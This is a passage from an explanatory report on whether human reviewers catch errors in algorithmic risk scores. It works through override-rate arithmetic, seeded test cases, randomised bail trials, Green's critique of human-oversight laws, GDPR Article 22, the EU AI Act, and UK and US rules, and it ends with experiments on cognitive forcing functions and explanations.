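| Right recommendations overridden | 10 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors left | 70 | 140 |

Each office would make 100 errors without review. With review, Office A makes 30 fewer and Office B makes 40 more. Staff in Office B override 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, which is what they would average by picking 50 files at random. Both offices have the same override rate, so a manager who sees only that rate can't tell them apart.

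The rate does set limits on how good or bad the review can be. If a share *e* of recommendations is wrong, staff override a share *r* of all of them, and *c* is the correct-override rate, then the share of errors left is

*e* + *r* − 2*ec*

If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override 5% of its recommendations, the error rate after review is 5% if every override is correct and 15% if none is. A very low or very high override rate can therefore prove that review is failing, provided the organisation knows how often the tool is wrong, but no override rate can prove that review works. Staff who override 1% of this tool's recommendations can correct at most a tenth of its errors, and staff who override 30% must be changing at least 20 correct recommendations in every 100 cases.

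### Published override rates

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner is likely to suffer it again. Officials quoted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) say officers accept its risk scores about 95% of the time. This figure is widely quoted, and *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, uses it as evidence that police leave the decision to the algorithm.

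These may not be separate measurements. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data.

Even if the 5% figure is accurate and current, it doesn't show whether officers changed the right scores. AlgorithmWatch and The Markup both describe officers raising a score when they see a higher risk. If nearly all overrides raise the score, and a tenth of scores are too low, officers could be correcting as many as half of those errors, or none.

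The women's later outcomes are also hard to interpret. About 14% of those with a "low" score and 8% of those with a "negligible" one reported further harm. A group with a real risk of 14% would produce the same result, so this doesn't mean that 14% of the low scores were wrong. A judicial review examined 98 killings, and in 55 of them VioGén had scored the woman as negligible or low risk. How badly this reflects on the scores depends on what share of all women receive a negligible or low one. If 80% do (an invented figure), the other 20% were about three times as likely to be killed, so the scores contained useful information.

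It is also hard to check whether the officers' overrides were right. When an officer raises a score, the woman gets more protection. If she then comes to no harm, the override may have prevented it or may have been unnecessary.

An override rate also needs a baseline: how often reviewers would have disagreed with the tool if they had never seen its recommendation. Two bail trials measured this by hiding the recommendation from judges in a random half of cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and 24.5% when it was visible. The corresponding figures from Utah, calculated from the decisions that Imai and colleagues report, are 57.7% and 51.7%. Seeing the recommendation therefore reduced disagreement by only about 6 percentage points in each trial. The Dane County judge agreed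 with the visible recommendation about three times out of four, but most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, so the agreement rate alone could exaggerate how much the judge relied on the tool.

The 95% agreement rate from Spain could likewise mean that officers deferred to the tool, or that they would usually have chosen the same risk level themselves. Experiments can separate the two by asking people for their own forecast before showing them the tool's, as Portela and colleagues did with RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. This shows how often people revise their forecast after seeing the tool's. The revision rate and the override rate need not add up to 100%, because someone who agrees with the tool from the start neither revises nor overrides.

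### Time per case and blind second review

Time per case is usually the easiest thing to measure, because the software can record when a reviewer opens a file and enters a decision. It is a good way to detect nominal review. If a file takes four minutes to read and reviewers decide half of their cases in 20 seconds, they aren't reading the files in those cases.

Spending more time on a file doesn't necessarily make the review better. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, people who lost money for wrong answers worked more slowly but were hardly more accurate. Average times can also mislead, because a reviewer who spends one minute on each of nine files and 51 minutes on the tenth, perhaps because she went to lunch, averages six minutes. The office should look at the whole distribution of times. It should also expect staff to leave files open for longer once they know that managers are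 timing them.

In a blind second review, another employee decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. This takes staff time but gives the office a baseline to compare the override rate with. If the first reviewers depart from the tool's recommendation in 5% of cases and the blind reviewers in 20%, the score seems to be influencing the first group a great deal, although the office can't yet tell whether the influence is good or bad.

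Agreement between the two reviewers is weak evidence of quality. Two people who each override 5% of recommendations at random will reach the same decision in about 90% of cases, because both usually accept the recommendation. A more informative measure is the share of the first reviewer's overrides that the second would also have made. Even this can mislead, because colleagues with the same training may share mistaken beliefs, such as the low-skill bail judges' distrust of defendants without a telephone.

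An organisation can investigate the cases where two opinions differ. This can settle a disagreement about the facts in the file, but it can't settle one about what will happen, because a third opinion would also be a forecast.

### How many seeded test cases are enough?

The office can test whether reviewers catch errors by adding cases with known errors, called seeded test cases, to their queue. It might attach another person's criminal record to a fictitious file, or replace some of the model's inputs with zeros, as the Allegheny fault did.

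Suppose the office wants to know whether a reviewer catches 80% of such errors or only 50%. It gives her *n* test cases and sets a pass mark of *m*. If her true catch rate is *p*, the probability that she passes is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *m* to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*.

| Test cases | Pass mark | Chance of passing if she catches 50% | Chance of passing if she catches 80% |
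|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 74% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 68% |
| 18 | 13 | 5% | 87% |
| 28 | 19 | 4% | 96% |

Five test cases are too few, since about one in five weak reviewers would pass and one in four good ones would fail. Eighteen is the smallest number of test cases that gives a weak reviewer at most a 5% chance of passing and a good one at least an 80% chance. If a reviewer handles 30 cases a day and one in 100 is a test, collecting 18 tests takes 60 working days.

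Comparing two groups requires more cases, because neither catch rate is known in advance. An office might want to compare quiet weeks with busy ones, which is the comparison missing from the research on caseloads. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of test cases for each group is roughly

7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3² ≈ 36

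An office would need about 290 cases in each sample to distinguish 80% from 70%. Most offices could therefore detect a collapse in the quality of review but not a gradual decline.

A high catch rate can also be misleading, because a reviewer who overrides every recommendation catches every seeded error. The test must therefore include cases in which staff have carefully checked that the recommendation is right. Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and frequent tests could make staff more alert than usual. The office also has to make sure that tests don't harm real people, for example by using fictitious files and stopping them before anyone acts on the decision.

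The main limit of seeded cases is that the office must know the right answer, which makes them a good test of whether reviewers notice bad data but a poor test of whether they can predict. The office can plant a false date of birth, but it can't plant a wrong forecast, because no single outcome proves a forecast wrong. It can partly test how staff use private information by including a relevant fact in a fictitious call and checking whether they take it into account, but this doesn't show whether they give the fact the right weight.

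To test how well its staff predict, an office needs to know how their cases turned out. If cases reach staff almost at random, the office can compare their decisions with the tool's at equal decision rates, as the researchers did with the bail judges. This comparison needs several years of records and gives imprecise results for individual reviewers. It may also count a decision as a mistake when the reviewer was pursuing a legitimate aim other than prediction.

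### A court trial that hid the score at random

An office that can randomise whether its staff see a prediction doesn't have to rely on how cases happened to reach them. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, about 40% of the cases in a larger trial. For every case, the Public Safety Assessment recommended either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

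Because of the selective labels problem, the court can count the releases that end in misconduct but not the needless bail orders.

Randomisation solves half of this problem, because both groups of defendants should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. The judge either releases these people or needlessly demands bail from them. So if the judge releases more of them in one group, he or she must be needlessly demanding bail from fewer of them there.

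Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. These numbers are invented:

| | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 600 | 615 | +15 |
| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 145 | −5 |
| Needless bail orders | unknown | unknown | −15 |

Showing the score prevents 20 errors, even though nobody knows how many needless bail orders there were in either group. If a needless bail order is ℓ times as bad as a release that ends in misconduct, the change in total harm is

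(change in releases that end in misconduct) − ℓ × (change in releases that end well)

In the example, this is −5 − 15ℓ, so showing the score is an improvement whatever the value of ℓ. In other cases, showing the score might raise one kind of error and lower the other, and whether it is an improvement would depend on ℓ.

The method assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told the defendant about the score. It also assumes that scores in earlier cases don't change how the judge decides later ones.

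In the real trial, showing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often but did not significantly change the number of errors for missed court dates, new offences or violent offences. The share of defendants who had to pay bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues published these fairly precise results in 2025, but the results come from interim data on one judge.

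The researchers also analysed bail and release recommendations separately, to see whether showing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly, and again found no significant improvement. Overrides that release a defendant are easier to check, because the outcome is visible. In Utah, 15.9% of the people whom judges released against a bail recommendation they had been shown had a new arrest or citation within two years. The figure was 23.9% among people for whom judges followed the recommendation and required bail. Judges may have been good at picking out the safer defendants, but the bail orders could also have affected how the others behaved.

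### Was the judge better than the tool?

The tool never decided a case alone in Dane County, but the researchers could still partly compare its errors with the judge's. Where the judge and the tool agreed, their errors were the same. Where the tool recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, the outcome showed which was right. The outcome was missing only where the judge required bail and the tool recommended release, which happened in 9.4% of the cases with a hidden score. For these cases, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results.

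The tool alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did. The researchers calculated that the judge's unaided decisions were preferable for violent offences if a needless bail order was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then offended. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. They found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 for which the tool was clearly better.

This does not necessarily contradict the study in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm, because the two comparisons are different. In Dane County the tool recommended bail for 36.5% of defendants in the hidden-score group, while the judge demanded it from 25.2%. About 5% of defendants in the trial had a new violent offence. If roughly the same share would have had one if released, at least 31 of the tool's bail recommendations per 100 defendants were unnecessary to prevent violence, as were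 at least 20 of the judge's bail orders. Much of the judge's advantage may therefore come from the formula that turns scores into recommendations, and a higher threshold for recommending bail might have removed that advantage. The trial is good evidence against following the recommendations automatically, but weak evidence that the judge could rank defendants by risk better than the scores did.

This method lets researchers test any other algorithm on the same cases without running a new trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, an open language model, and its recommendations would also have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions. The result applies to that model and those instructions, and newer models might do better.

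The Utah trial was larger, with 9,855 cases. Imai and colleagues used it to study whether a bail order would change a defendant's behaviour, since some defendants would offend either way and others would not offend either way. They had to make the stronger assumption that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice was unrelated to how the defendant would behave. This is unusually plausible in Utah because the researchers had all the documents the judges saw, including police officers' written statements. But they had to use a language model to convert those statements into numbers, and the conversion may have lost details that influenced a judge.

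Researchers found that whether judges did better with the score depended on how much harm one attributes to bail, offences and unnecessary orders. Judges were harsher than the tool and became more lenient when they saw its score, so the score looked more helpful the more harm one attributed to bail. An office can't decide how to weigh these harms by collecting more data.

The small effects in these trials are typical of the wider research. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of criminal justice tools and concluded that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

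### What if reviewers change as they get used to the score?

Both trials randomised cases or defendants, so the same judge saw recommendations in some cases and not in others. If seeing a recommendation in one case affects how a judge decides later ones, the cases without a recommendation do not show how judges decide when they have no tool. Wang and Baiocchi report that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no such effect but may have had too little data to detect it.

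Their example of developing automation bias shows how the problem arises. In simplified form, the chance that a reviewer agrees with a recommendation she can see is

*q* + *a* + *bS*

where *q* is how often she would agree without seeing it, *a* is the immediate effect of seeing it, and *S* measures her recent exposure, from 0 for none to 1 for constant use. The number *b* is the strength of the habit. Suppose *q* is 70%, *a* is 5 points and *b* is 20 points. In a trial that shows half of the recommendations, *S* averages about 0.5 once it has settled, so she agrees with 85% of those she sees. When the office later introduces the tool for every case, *S* rises to 1 and she agrees with 95%. The trial suggested that the tool would raise agreement by 15 points, but the real increase is 25.

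Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects. The immediate effect is what happens when a reviewer first receives the tool's help, and the habituation effect is how much this changes with regular use. Their sum is the global effect, which is the difference between always having the tool and never having it. If the tool at first prevents 4 errors per 100 cases, but reviewers who are used to it make 6 more errors per 100 than first-time users, the global effect is 2 extra errors per 100 cases. The skilling effect is how people who relied on the tool perform once the office takes it away, compared with people who never had it. If they do worse, they have probably lost some of their skill.

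To separate the immediate effect of giving reviewers a score from the effect of getting used to it, an organisation has to randomise reviewers rather than cases. It randomly assigns some reviewers to always have the score, some to never have it, some to receive it at different dates, and the rest to start with it and lose it at different dates. At each date, comparing reviewers who have just received the score with those who have never had it gives the immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with those who have just received it gives the habituation effect.

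With five periods, this design requires ten different schedules, so the office needs at least ten reviewers, and many more for precise results. Wang and Baiocchi tested it only with mathematics and simulations, so nobody yet knows how well it works in a real office. For a small team, they suggest considering a simpler trial in which half of the reviewers always have the score and half never do. This can show whether the score improves decisions after several months, but a disappointing result could mean either that the score never helped or that it helped until reviewers stopped thinking about it.

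## What does the law require of human review?

An organisation has to test its reviewers to know whether they catch errors, but the law rarely requires this. In his 2022 survey of rules on human oversight of government algorithms, Green found none that required agencies to test how well people and an algorithm worked together before adopting it.

The survey covers 41 documents: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on criminal risk assessments or the Allegheny tool. Green sorts them into three groups by what they require of the people involved.

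Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best-known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An EU directive places similar limits on police and other criminal justice authorities. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa also prohibit solely automated decisions by default, whereas Bahrain, Brazil, Québec and Uganda allow them but require safeguards. Twelve of the laws let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision about them.

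Another fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. A Canadian directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision whenever a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. In the United States, the organisations that develop and run risk assessments stress that staff can override the assessments. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, says agencies should encourage staff to do so where appropriate.

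The other seven documents require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of them defines the word precisely, but Green finds three conditions in them. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, they must understand how it works, and they must consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

### Green's objections

Green first objects that people can't do what these rules expect of them.

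A ban on solely automated decisions changes little in courts and child protection, where a person usually makes the final decision already. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the ban by having an employee sign each decision, so the law may encourage nominal review. The right to request human review afterwards is also limited, because people have to know about it and use it after the decision has harmed them, and the reviewer may judge the case no better than the algorithm did.

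Requiring discretion doesn't help if people use it badly. Green cites Fussey and Murray (2020), who found that London police thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges tend to override algorithms more readily, but Green argues that these overrides are usually harmful, because judges detain people the tool recommends releasing and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

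Green doubts that the conditions for meaningful review would help much either. Judges already have the authority to override the score. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and people find it harder to spot a model's errors when they can see how it works. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Reviewers may also be unable to balance the score against other considerations, because seeing it can unconsciously change how much weight they give to risk.

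Human review raises an old problem with automation. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks checking the predictions is harder than the staff's original job.

He also objects that requiring human review does harm even when reviewers achieve nothing, because it makes a bad tool look safe. He says that if officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. If it leaves out something essential to the decision, they should add the missing factor or stop using it.

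The requirement also moves blame from the people who chose the tool to the employees who operate it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics complained. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies that supplied the system blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green accepts that they should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use.

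Better review would not fully answer this objection. Reviewers could correct a facial recognition system's mistakes, but people who object to police surveillance would still have reason to oppose the system, and would find it harder to persuade others.

### State v. Loomis

Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk COMPAS scores, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, and that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him.

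The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also had to explain what other factors independently supported the sentence. The court required any report containing the scores to include written warnings, including one that studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS rated minority offenders as riskier than they were. It relied on judges to use discretion in weighing the scores. Indiana's supreme court had reasoned similarly in *Malenchik v. State* in 2010.

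The Wisconsin court praised risk assessments for improving sentencing, but accepted the one in this case because the judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without it. Green considers this circular, since a score can't improve sentences if it never changes any.

Green slightly overstates the contradiction, because the court did allow scores to influence some decisions, such as the conditions of probation and whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison. But diverting an offender is hard to separate from deciding whether to imprison him, and judges would have to use a score for one part of a sentence without letting it affect another. The experiments on anchoring give little reason to think they can. The written warnings are also weak, because a judge learns from them that scores are sometimes wrong, but not whether the score in front of her is too high. She could therefore ignore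 a good score or adjust a score in the wrong direction.

### Proof before use

Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing, and then win approval for it from the public or an elected body, before using it for important decisions. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone or that governments should never use them.

The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by whether rigorous, transparent tests have shown it to be accurate and fair. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could make most decisions by itself, and too much human involvement might make them worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion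 and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. They should also do so in the remaining cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

If people are going to work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can oversee it. Green suggests experiments first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency would adopt it only if the results were good, and would then monitor how staff used it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

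Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. City departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could invite public comments, as they already do for new regulations.

### What can people say in defence of human review?

One reply is that people deserve a human decision even if it is no more accurate. Green cites Binns (2020), who argues that treating people as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites studies which found that people see decisions by algorithms as less fair and feel dehumanised by them. But this argument supports only reviewers who consider the case, since a doctor who signs denials without opening the patients' files does nothing for their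 dignity. A general right to a human decision may also be unwise, according to Huq (2020), another paper Green cites. Someone wrongly refused a benefit might prefer a decision by a more accurate machine.

A stronger reply is that the right to contest a decision can give the reviewer a specific claim to check. A person who objects to a refusal often supplies a fact the model lacked, such as proof that she has repaid a debt. Checking that fact is much easier than guessing which of a thousand scores is wrong. The experiments Green relies on don't test how well reviewers check such facts. But his point about the burden on individuals still applies. Cigna expected few patients to appeal its denials, so a right to contest can't replace checks on the cases nobody appeals.

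Some reviewers also do better than Green's summary of the evidence implies. He acknowledges that Allegheny's staff limited the damage from wrong scores, but counters with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Stronger evidence came later, from Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado and the court trial in Dane County. The Colorado teams seem to have used their tool well even though it left out the current allegation, which Green would presumably treat as a reason to change or drop the tool.

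These results weaken his claim about what people can do, but they support his demand for evidence, since researchers got them only by testing the tools on real cases. They also reveal a problem with the tests he proposes. Laypeople in an experiment haven't heard a caller describe an injured child, so they could fail with a tool that would help trained staff. If an agency needed good results from such experiments first, it might never run the field trial that would show the tool's value. Approving a small randomised trial would be a sensible compromise, provided the agency had to stop if the results were poor.

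A law can make the organisation responsible for the quality of review. The GDPR partly does this by placing its duties on the organisation that controls the data rather than on the employee who reviews the case. Such a law wouldn't have stopped Detroit's police chief from blaming his officers on television, but it gives regulators a reason to examine the organisation as well as the officers.

### What do current laws demand?

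Five laws partly define good human review, but none sets a minimum time per case, limits caseloads, or requires proof that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

| Law | What the reviewer needs | Nearest thing to proof |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, according to regulators' guidance | A record of how far people are involved, according to the same guidance |
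| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (postponed) | Competence, training, authority and support | The developer's assessment of what oversight the system needs |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, with no detailed definition | None |
| California, SB 1120 | A medical licence or similar, and competence in the clinical issue | Periodic reviews of the tool's performance |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director's independent judgement | None |

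### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with serious effects only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The text doesn't specify how much human involvement keeps a decision from being "solely" automated. Under guidance from the EU's data protection regulators, revised in 2018, oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance sets no minimum review time, but it indirectly rules out reviews as fast as Cigna's. Britain's data regulator warned in 2020 that a decision is still solely automated if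 a person has only "rubber-stamped" it.

Green reads both sets of guidance as also warning that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This makes the override rate a test of whether review is genuine, but it isn't a reliable one.

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people might not get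 an explanation from either company, because the agency would owe them none if it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't produced.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the score and the customer. But the court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on the score for the article to apply, or how a lender could show that its staff used their own judgement. The test also depends on the score's influence rather than its accuracy, so even where staff would make fewer errors by accepting every score, doing so would make their decisions more likely to count as automated.

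Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents national governments, seems to have agreed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* noted that an early Council draft had dropped the change, and the Council's explanatory note from April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), says that the compromise text keeps the prohibition.

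A smaller change was still in the Council of the EU's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under it, an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, so the change would make it easier for a lender to offer human intervention after a decision instead of having staff check each application. Human review would then depend more on whether refused applicants complained.

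The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has adopted its own (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). Until the two agree on a new text, the existing Article 22 applies.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, passed in 2024, is much more detailed. It classifies several uses of statistical prediction as "high-risk", including credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

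Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

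"Support" could be read to include enough time, but the Act doesn't say so. It also doesn't mention algorithm aversion, so an organisation could train its staff to be suspicious of every score and make more errors than before, while believing it had followed Article 14.

The Act comes closest to prescribing how to carry out a review in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police database. At least two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This gives more protection than review by one person, though two people can make the same mistake. There is no such rule for risk scores.

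None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Parliament and the Council agreed in May to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Society for Computers & Law, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Council confirmed the agreement on 13 May (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The delay also covers the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. People who don't know about the system are unlikely to contest its results.

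### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. The new rules, in force since February 2026, define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

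The Act puts the regulators' word into law, but the word now matters less because organisations can make most important decisions automatically if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

This partly addresses Green's complaint that such laws encourage nominal review. A British lender has less reason to pay somebody to sign every refusal, because it can automate the decision openly. But the new rules depend heavily on people contesting bad decisions, and they set no standard for how carefully the lender must reconsider a contested case.

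### American state laws

Several American states have introduced rules for their own agencies. Spatola names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as building stronger frameworks, with measures such as inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. He welcomes these but says current policy debates mostly concern whether a person can technically intervene, and seldom whether that person is in a position to examine the output properly. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after using it for some time.

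Laws on health insurance are more specific about what the reviewer must do. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting an algorithm deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically, but the law doesn't require them to measure how often reviewers catch its mistakes.

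Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

Both laws let insurers approve claims automatically. This makes sense if a wrong denial is worse than a wrong approval, and it saves the doctors' time for cases where a patient could lose care. Bulk denials like those reported at Cigna would be hard to reconcile with either law, because California requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history and Arizona requires a separate review of each denial.

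But insurers can satisfy a rule about who decides without giving that person enough time. Even before SB 1120, California required a competent clinician to make denials based on medical necessity. The state also sets deadlines for insurers to decide on requests for care, but it sets no minimum time that a doctor must spend on a file. An insurer with too few doctors could meet every deadline by having them read less of each file.

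These laws also leave out many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Federal law generally prevents states from applying their insurance rules to such plans.

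## Which changes to the reviewing task help?

Within legal limits, an organisation decides when reviewers see the score, what appears beside it, and which cases reach them. Most changes take up reviewers' time. In the earlier example, the agency's five reviewers have 150 hours a week for 3,000 flagged cases, so one more minute per case would use 50 of those hours.

Short delays also lengthen the queue. If a reviewer is busy 90% of the time with 12-minute reviews, each new case has a calculated average wait of 108 minutes. If each review takes 30 seconds longer, that wait rises to about three hours. If each takes two minutes longer, cases arrive faster than she can review them, and the queue keeps growing.

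### Making people think before they see the score

An office can require reviewers to record their own forecast before they see the score. In the experiments on rearrest, this improved accuracy slightly or not at all, though Swaroop's hurried participants followed bad advice less often when they had answered first. The office also gets a record of what its staff would have decided without the score. But an honest forecast could easily take two minutes, which a busy reviewer doesn't have, and she could type in a placeholder instead. People who commit early may also defend their first view, as the Douglas County teams perhaps did.

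A lighter version only interrupts the reviewer. Psychologists call all such measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" stop people from acting on a first impression.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three changes to the reviewing task in an experiment with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it. In a quarter of the cases, the researchers had it fail to detect the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so its suggestion was wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds while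 the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (approximate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The first two rows are published averages, and the last row follows from them. When the AI was wrong, 64% of the people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient, compared with 48% of those with a forcing function. Both groups did much worse in these cases than people who had no AI.

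The two groups had nearly the same overall accuracy. The forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but seem to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right, which happened three times as often. If the same effects held for an algorithm that was wrong in only 10% of cases, the forcing functions would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points (0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.6). The 5-point loss may be partly chance, but more thinking may not reduce errors in an office with an accurate tool.

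Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing functions, so their experiment can't show whether a pause works better than a click. The task was also closer to checking input data than to forecasting, because anyone who looked carefully at the photograph could see what the AI had missed. Participants who trusted or liked a version more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs.

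*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, lists cognitive forcing among the measures with a positive effect. But in the experiment closest to the work of a court or clinic, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations caused. They failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy difficult thinking. The experiment, which *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises, had 373 participants and concerned the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

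A 30-second wait for each of 3,000 cases adds up to 25 hours a week. Much less of that time is lost if the reviewer reads the file while she waits, so an office that wants a pause should let her open the file immediately and hold back only the score. But a reviewer who is behind may well use the 30 seconds to finish her notes on the previous case instead.

### Explaining the score

Explanations are popular because they seem to give the reviewer something to check. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) tested several kinds on 559 online participants. Each participant judged how likely each of 30 real defendants was to commit another crime before trial. Some saw a list of the facts that had raised or lowered the defendant's risk score. Others saw counterfactuals, which are examples of changes to the defendant's profile that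 would turn a high score low or a low score high.

The researchers measured how far each version closed the gap between people who had no score and the algorithm itself.

| What participants saw | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Score only | 56% |
| Score and all the facts that raised or lowered it | 54% |
| Score and only the most influential facts | 47% |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change any fact | 45% |
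| Score and counterfactuals that could change only three important facts | 38% |

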